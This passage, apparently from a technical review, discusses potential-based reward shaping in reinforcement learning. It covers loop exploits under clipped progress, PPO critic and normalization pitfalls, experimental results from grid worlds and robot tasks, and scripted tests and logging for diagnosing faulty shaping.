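Clipped progress, max(0, Φ(s′) − Φ(s)), rewards progress without penalizing setbacks. All 20 runs with it failed, and when the trained agents always took their most probable action, they returned to an earlier state in at least 99.7% of episodes. With the same distance in potential-based form, 17 of 20 runs learned, so the distance information wasn't the problem.

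The agents also found loops that earn more than the one calculated by hand, in which the agent steps back and forth between two neighboring cells. That loop would earn 6.4 in a full episode, but episodes that ran out of time collected 11.0 to 11.5. The agents probably took longer walks, which waste fewer actions on turning around. At roughly 0.035 per step, such a loop is worth about 3.5 at γ = 0.99, compared with 2.0 for the two-cell loop. A designer who has calculated the value of one loop should treat it as the minimum an agent could earn by looping.

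Looping agents can look safe because fewer of their episodes end in lava. During the first 500,000 steps of the lava task, 7.7% of episodes with clipped progress ended in lava, compared with 22.5% with the success reward alone. The share was higher with the straight-line potential (53.3%) and the shortest-path potential (28.9%) because, as described earlier, negative potentials make any ending look good to the agent.

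Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried lowering the potential of cells next to the lava, which didn't help. This isn't surprising, because a lower potential just before the episode ends increases the reward for the last step. The change also penalizes the only route to the goal, which passes through a gap in the lava.

The shortest-path potential helped because it leads the agent through that gap. With the success reward alone, the agent never crossed the lava line in 88% of the episodes that ran out of time. The improvement over the success reward alone was barely statistically significant with the 7 × 7 view (p = 0.0499) but clearer with the 5 × 5 view (p = 0.007).

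### Correct shaping, failed runs

In the easier wall task with the 5 × 5 view, three of ten runs with the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops and never learned, while all ten runs with the success reward alone learned.

One possible cause of the failures was the small positive reward that a negative potential gives at every step. In the failed runs, episodes that ran out of time collected 2.51 to 2.77 in reward before discounting, while successful ones collected 2.11 to 2.14. Khabibullaev and Dandekar therefore raised every potential except the terminal one by 1, so that standing still gave the agent a small negative reward. Two of ten runs still never learned, so the per-step reward can't be the whole explanation, and the cause remains unknown.

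These failures are also too few for firm conclusions. Average success was 0.65 with the shortest-path potential and 0.94 without shaping, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.22). The straight-line potential had a smaller but more consistent effect, lowering average success from 0.94 to 0.82 (p = 0.002), although every run eventually learned. This suggests that shaping can slow learning even when it leaves the best policy unchanged.

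The study tested one algorithm, with one group of settings, on two small grids, and did not use a robot arm. The result for clipped progress will probably carry over to other tasks where a loop is worth much more than success, because all 20 runs showed it and the arithmetic explains it. It's much harder to predict whether the unexplained failures would occur on an arm.

### Why a correct reward can train badly

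PPO relies on a *critic*, a network that estimates future reward. It judges an action by adding up the critic's errors after that action. Each error is

δ = reward + γ × critic(s′) − critic(s),

and an error n steps later counts for (γλ)ⁿ, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. Khabibullaev and Dandekar used γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, so each further step multiplies the weight by about 0.94.

In the pick-and-place example, success comes 22 steps after the lift, so the success reward keeps only 26% of its size, compared with 80% under γ alone. The critic makes up for this once it is well trained, because it already predicts success when the object is in the air, but it can't do this early in training.

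The same weighting can temporarily undo the match between discount factors. If the critic outputs zero everywhere, PPO in effect discounts at 0.94 while F uses 0.99. Holding a lifted object forever then looks better than dropping it by

3 × (0.99 − 0.9405)/(1 − 0.9405) ≈ 2.5,

although shaping should make no difference between them. The problem disappears once the critic has learned V − Φ, the true value minus the potential. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that every δ is then the same as it would be without shaping, provided that terminal states have a potential of 0, the learner handles time limits correctly, and the program doesn't normalize rewards.

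#### A critic that can't infer the potential

The critic can't learn V − Φ if its inputs don't reveal Φ. In the grid worlds, Φ depends on the agent's position on the whole map, but the critic receives only the window. The study suggests this as one of two explanations for the failed runs, but tests neither.

A robot arm can have the same problem if the simulator calculates Φ from the object's exact height but the critic's only input is a camera image. Suppose the image doesn't show whether a grasped object has left the table. Shaping should lower the critic's estimate by 1 if the object is still on the table and by 3 if it has been lifted, but the critic can't distinguish the two cases, so it can only use an average, say 2. The error is then about 2 too high when the arm lifts the object and about 2 too low when the arm lowers it.

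Giving the critic the current stage as an extra input should help, and the robot doesn't need the critic after training. But Khabibullaev and Dandekar cite mixed findings on critics that receive more information than the policy.

#### Reward normalization

The study's other untested explanation is that the scale of the rewards changes during training. Many training programs divide every reward by a running estimate of how widely returns vary. At any one moment R and F are divided by the same number, but that number changes as training proceeds. Suppose it is 1 while the robot only lifts and drops the object, and rises to 4 once the robot starts to succeed. The penalty for a drop then shrinks from 3 to 0.75 and the success reward from 10 to 2.5, while the critic's estimates still reflect the old scale.

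Bahrpeyma suggests logging the task reward and the shaping reward separately, and considering separate normalization if the size of the shaping matters.

Subtracting the average reward is riskier than dividing. If the program subtracts 0.05 at every step, an endless episode loses 5, so the robot can avoid the loss by ending the episode early, perhaps by dropping the object.

#### Repaying bonuses late

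A correction that is exact in theory can also be far too large in practice. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested several corrections in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with long episodes and rare rewards, where agents received bonuses for exploring. One of these corrections, described earlier, takes back all the bonuses on the last step of the episode. The penalty equals the bonuses' discounted value divided by the discount accumulated by then. In the pick-and-place example, canceling bonuses worth 2.80 would require a penalty of about 21 at step 199 and about 64,000 at step 999.

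Agents with this correction never scored in the game, although each version was run only once. Subtracting each bonus one step later worked better, but agents still did worse than with the uncorrected bonus. Forbes and colleagues got their best results by adjusting a bonus only when the critic's estimates suggested that the bonus would change which actions looked best, and phasing in this adjustment during training.

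### Constant shifts of the potential

Adding a constant to every non-terminal potential leaves the best policy unchanged if episodes end in terminal states, but it can decide whether a new learner follows the shaping at all. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the reason for Q-learning. If every estimate starts at Q₀, the first update raises an action's estimate only if

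reward + γQ₀ > Q₀, or reward > (1 − γ)Q₀.

Shaping guides the learner only if progress earns more than this threshold and idling or a setback earns no more than it. With Q₀ = 0, the example's potentials of 0, 1 and 3 meet this condition. The shifted potentials of −3, −2 and 0 do not, because leaving the object alone earns 0.03 per step, so a new learner would start by favoring inaction.

The proposed remedy adds b/(γ − 1) to the potential of each non-terminal state, which raises the reward on each non-terminal step by b. If the task's own reward is normally r per step, the right value is b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r.

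Müller and Kudenko tested this in a 25 × 25 grid with γ = 0.95 and initial estimates (Q₀) of −1, 0 and 1. When only the goal gave a reward, the agents failed to learn the best route within 250,000 steps unless b matched the initial estimates. When every step gave a reward of −1, the matching shift worked in some runs, but in others the agent kept returning to the state where an earlier episode had been cut off. With Q₀ = 0, the shift lowers non-terminal potentials by 20, which adds 20 to the reward for any ending. The program counted a cut-off as an ending, so cut-offs earned the extra 20 too.

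They also trained neural networks on two standard control tasks. In Cart Pole, where each step earns 1 until the pole falls, shaping sped up learning when b was zero or negative, but agents learned almost nothing when b was positive. This is probably because a positive b rewards letting the pole fall. With γ = 0.99, b = 1 adds 100 to the reward on the step when it falls. In Mountain Car, where each step earns −1, only b = 0 and b = 1 worked reliably. The formula gives b = 1, which worked best.

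The shift in the wall task corresponds to b = −0.01 and brought no improvement. PPO doesn't choose actions by comparing stored estimates, so the formula doesn't apply to it directly. A designer using PPO would do better to try two or three shifts and watch how episodes end than to rely on the formula.

### Evidence from robots

For *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023), Jeon, Heim and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to run at a commanded speed. They compared three versions of the reward. The first used only basic running rewards, the second added per-step rewards for an upright torso, a target height and a symmetrical leg posture, and the third added the same three quantities as potentials. After ten training runs of each, the humanoid ran about equally well with all three. The potentials made learning only slightly faster, but the variance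 between runs was 0.95 with them, compared with 1.91 for the per-step rewards and 2.03 for the basic rewards.

The potentials were also much easier to tune. Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each added reward from one tenth to ten times its usual value. Large weights on the per-step rewards made the robot run worse, especially for the upright-torso reward, because a running robot naturally leans and sways. Changing the weights on the potentials had much less effect.

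The form of shaping they used is probably part of the reason. They left the discount out of the shaping term F because including it made training unstable, but PPO still used γ = 0.99. The undiscounted difference in potential equals correctly discounted shaping plus (1 − γ)Φ, so it adds a per-step reward at 1% of the potential's weight. At ten times the usual weight, this extra reward from the height potential is at most 0.1 per step, whereas the direct height reward is up to 20 and the reward for matching the commanded forward and sideways speed is at most 10.

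Müller and Kudenko describe a problem that may explain the instability. If Φ is positive, F is negative for any improvement smaller than Φ(1 − γ)/γ. In the example, a lifted object has a potential of 3, so progress of less than about 0.03 per step earns a negative reward. A potential that rises from 3 to 4 over 21 carrying steps gains 0.048 per step, which is enough to keep F positive. If the robot acted five times as often with the same γ, the gain would be less than 0.01 per step, and F would be about −0.02 all the way to the goal. The humanoid acts 100 times a second, so its improvements per step are presumably small too.

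Tan and colleagues kept the discount and still trained real robots successfully. Müller and Kudenko's alternative to leaving it out is a potential that grows exponentially with progress, so that the smallest rewarded improvement is the same at every stage.

Tests on manipulation tasks tell us more about stalling than about repeated grasping. The closest case is the robot that stalled when Tan and colleagues removed their policy-invariant shaping, and they don't describe it dropping and regrasping objects. Success also fell, from 85.0% to between 62.5% and 70.0%, when they kept the shaping but used one progress estimate instead of the average of three. In theory a poor potential doesn't change the best policy, but here it cost a third to a half as much success as removing the shaping. (Their system also uses estimated progress to decide when the task is complete, so a worse estimate affects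 the success reward too.)

More guidance doesn't always help. *AtomicRL* started from a weak policy and found, with one of its two learning algorithms, that rewards for whole subtasks worked better than rewards for continuous progress. It attributes this to dense rewards speeding up early learning but later distracting from the success reward, so it reduces their weight during training. Bahrpeyma warns that multiplying F by a changing weight breaks the cancellation. The weight has to be part of the potential, as in γw′Φ(s′) − wΦ(s), where w and w′ are the weights before and after the update.

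To test directly for the drop loop, one could train the same arm separately with entry bonuses, clipped progress and F, using the same seeds and starting positions, and count the grasps in each episode.

### Replaying scripted behavior before training

Bahrpeyma recommends testing for profitable cycles and for errors at terminal states. A short script can run both tests before training by moving the robot through a known sequence and recording each reward.

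Three scripts cover most of the faults in the example. The first grasps, lifts and drops the object. The second starts with the object in the air, lowers it below the lift threshold and raises it again. The third lifts the object and holds it until a 200-step limit. The table gives the discounted sum of the added rewards, with γ = 0.99 and steps counted from the start of each script.

| Added reward | Grasp, lift and drop (10 steps) | Lower and raise (2 steps) | Lift and hold until the limit |
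|---|---|---|---|
| Entry bonuses | 2.80 | 1.98 | 2.80 |
| Each bonus once per episode | 2.80, then 0 when repeated | 0 | 2.80 |
| F with negative values set to zero | 2.76 | 1.95 | 2.76 |
| Plain differences, final potential kept | 0.06 | −0.02 | 2.80 |
| Matched F, final potential kept | 0 | −0.06 | 0.40 |
| Matched F, final potential set to 0 | 0 | −0.06 | 0 |

The −0.06 is normal for two steps with a lifted object.

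The last reward before the limit is also worth checking. It should be −0.03 if the program keeps the potential and −3 if it sets the potential to 0. A value of 0 means the program skips F on the last step.

Some simulation software resets an episode automatically and returns the first state of the next one, so F uses the wrong final potential. In the example, the next episode starts with a free object, whose potential is 0, so the mistake gives the same result as deliberately setting the final potential to 0. The script can reveal the mistake by starting the next episode with the object already in the gripper.

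Whether to keep the final potential depends on whether the learner bootstraps at the limit. The designer can check this by making the critic output 1 for every state and reading the learner's one-step target for the last step. The target is F + 0.99 if the learner bootstraps and F if it doesn't.

A real or simulated gripper won't always follow the script to the exact step. For potential-based shaping this doesn't matter, because any sequence of actions, even a random one, should satisfy

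Σ γᵗFₜ = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

apart from rounding. The value of γ has to come from the learner's settings, and the rewards from before any normalization. A gap that grows while the robot holds the object points to mismatched discount factors. A sudden gap at a drop suggests that the program ignores negative values, and a gap on the last step suggests an error in how it handles the end of an episode.

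Another script should hold the object still with a light grip, then hold it still right at the lift threshold. The program should record no new grasps or lifts. If it records any, the sensor readings are triggering them.

### What to log during training

A success rate alone can hide a loop, so the log should also record how often the robot enters each stage, how often it falls back to an earlier one, and how long it takes from the first lift to success. These are the values for the example with a 200-step limit:

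| Behavior | Grasps | Lifts | Returns to an earlier stage | Steps from first lift to success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place the object at step 30 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 22 |
| Loop 16 times, then place it | 17 | 17 | 16 | 182 |
| Loop until the limit | 20 | 20 | 20 | No success |
| Bob across the threshold until the limit | 1 | 96 | About 95 | No success |
| Hold the object until the limit | 1 | 1 | 0 | No success |
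| Wait 169 steps, then place it | 1 | 1 | 0 | 22 |

The last row looks normal unless the log also includes the time of the first grasp, which is step 174 instead of step 5.

A robot may grasp an object repeatedly because it is exploiting a bonus or because it is still learning and keeps dropping things. If it is still learning, drops should become rarer as its success rate rises. If drops become more common while total reward rises and success stays flat or falls, a reward loop is the likely cause. Bahrpeyma therefore recommends comparing the shaped return with the task's own reward throughout training.

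Other patterns point to more specific faults:

| Pattern | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| Far more lifts than grasps | A repeatable lift bonus, or noise at the threshold |
| Many grasps while the gripper stays closed | A flickering contact signal |
| The object stays in the air until time runs out | A reward for stalling, or a leftover potential at the limit |
| Drops cluster just before the limit | The program sets the final potential to 0 and the learner also bootstraps |
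| A long wait before the first grasp | Negative potentials with an undiscounted learner |
| Many episodes end early in failure | Negative potentials that make any ending look good |
| The log records a lift while the object is still on the table | A faulty stage detector |

The detector fault occurs in practice. *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes "stage leakage", in which the reward moved on to the next stage before the robot had a secure grasp, after the experimenters removed the part of the reward model that identifies the physical stage. Comparing a sample of logged stages with video would reveal this fault.

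The stage at which progress stops is also informative. An and colleagues tested a reward that kept giving the maximum for completed stages. The robot stayed at the third of four stages for about 3,000 training iterations because the rewards it was already receiving were much larger than the small early rewards for the fourth. In *FlowDPG*, removing the reward for progress within a stage caused gradual losses over the whole sequence, and the share of stages completed ended at 80%. Also removing the stage-completion bonus caused a sharp drop at one stage, opening the case.

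The log should also show the shaping return separately for each way an episode can end. With matched F, the discounted total in the example is 0 for a success and, if the program keeps the final potential, 0.40 for an episode that ends with the object in the air. With plain differences, the 0.40 becomes 2.80. Undiscounted totals are less useful because even correct shaping gives −0.69 for placing the object at step 30 and −2.79 for holding it until the limit.

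If a trained robot repeats itself, the designer can replay the loop and add up the rewards to see whether they encourage it, because an agent can also loop without any incentive. Without shaping, agents that took their most probable actions in the lava task timed out in 38% of episodes, and in every one of those episodes the agent was going in circles. With potential-based shaping, the discounted sum of the shaping rewards over a loop of k steps from state s should be (γᵏ − 1)Φ(s). If the sum matches and the task's own reward adds nothing, the reward isn't the problem. The designer should then check the critic's inputs, the normalization and λ.

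A single successful run doesn't rule out such failures. If 30% of runs fail, as they did with the shortest-path potential, the chance that every run succeeds is 34% with three runs and about 3% with ten.
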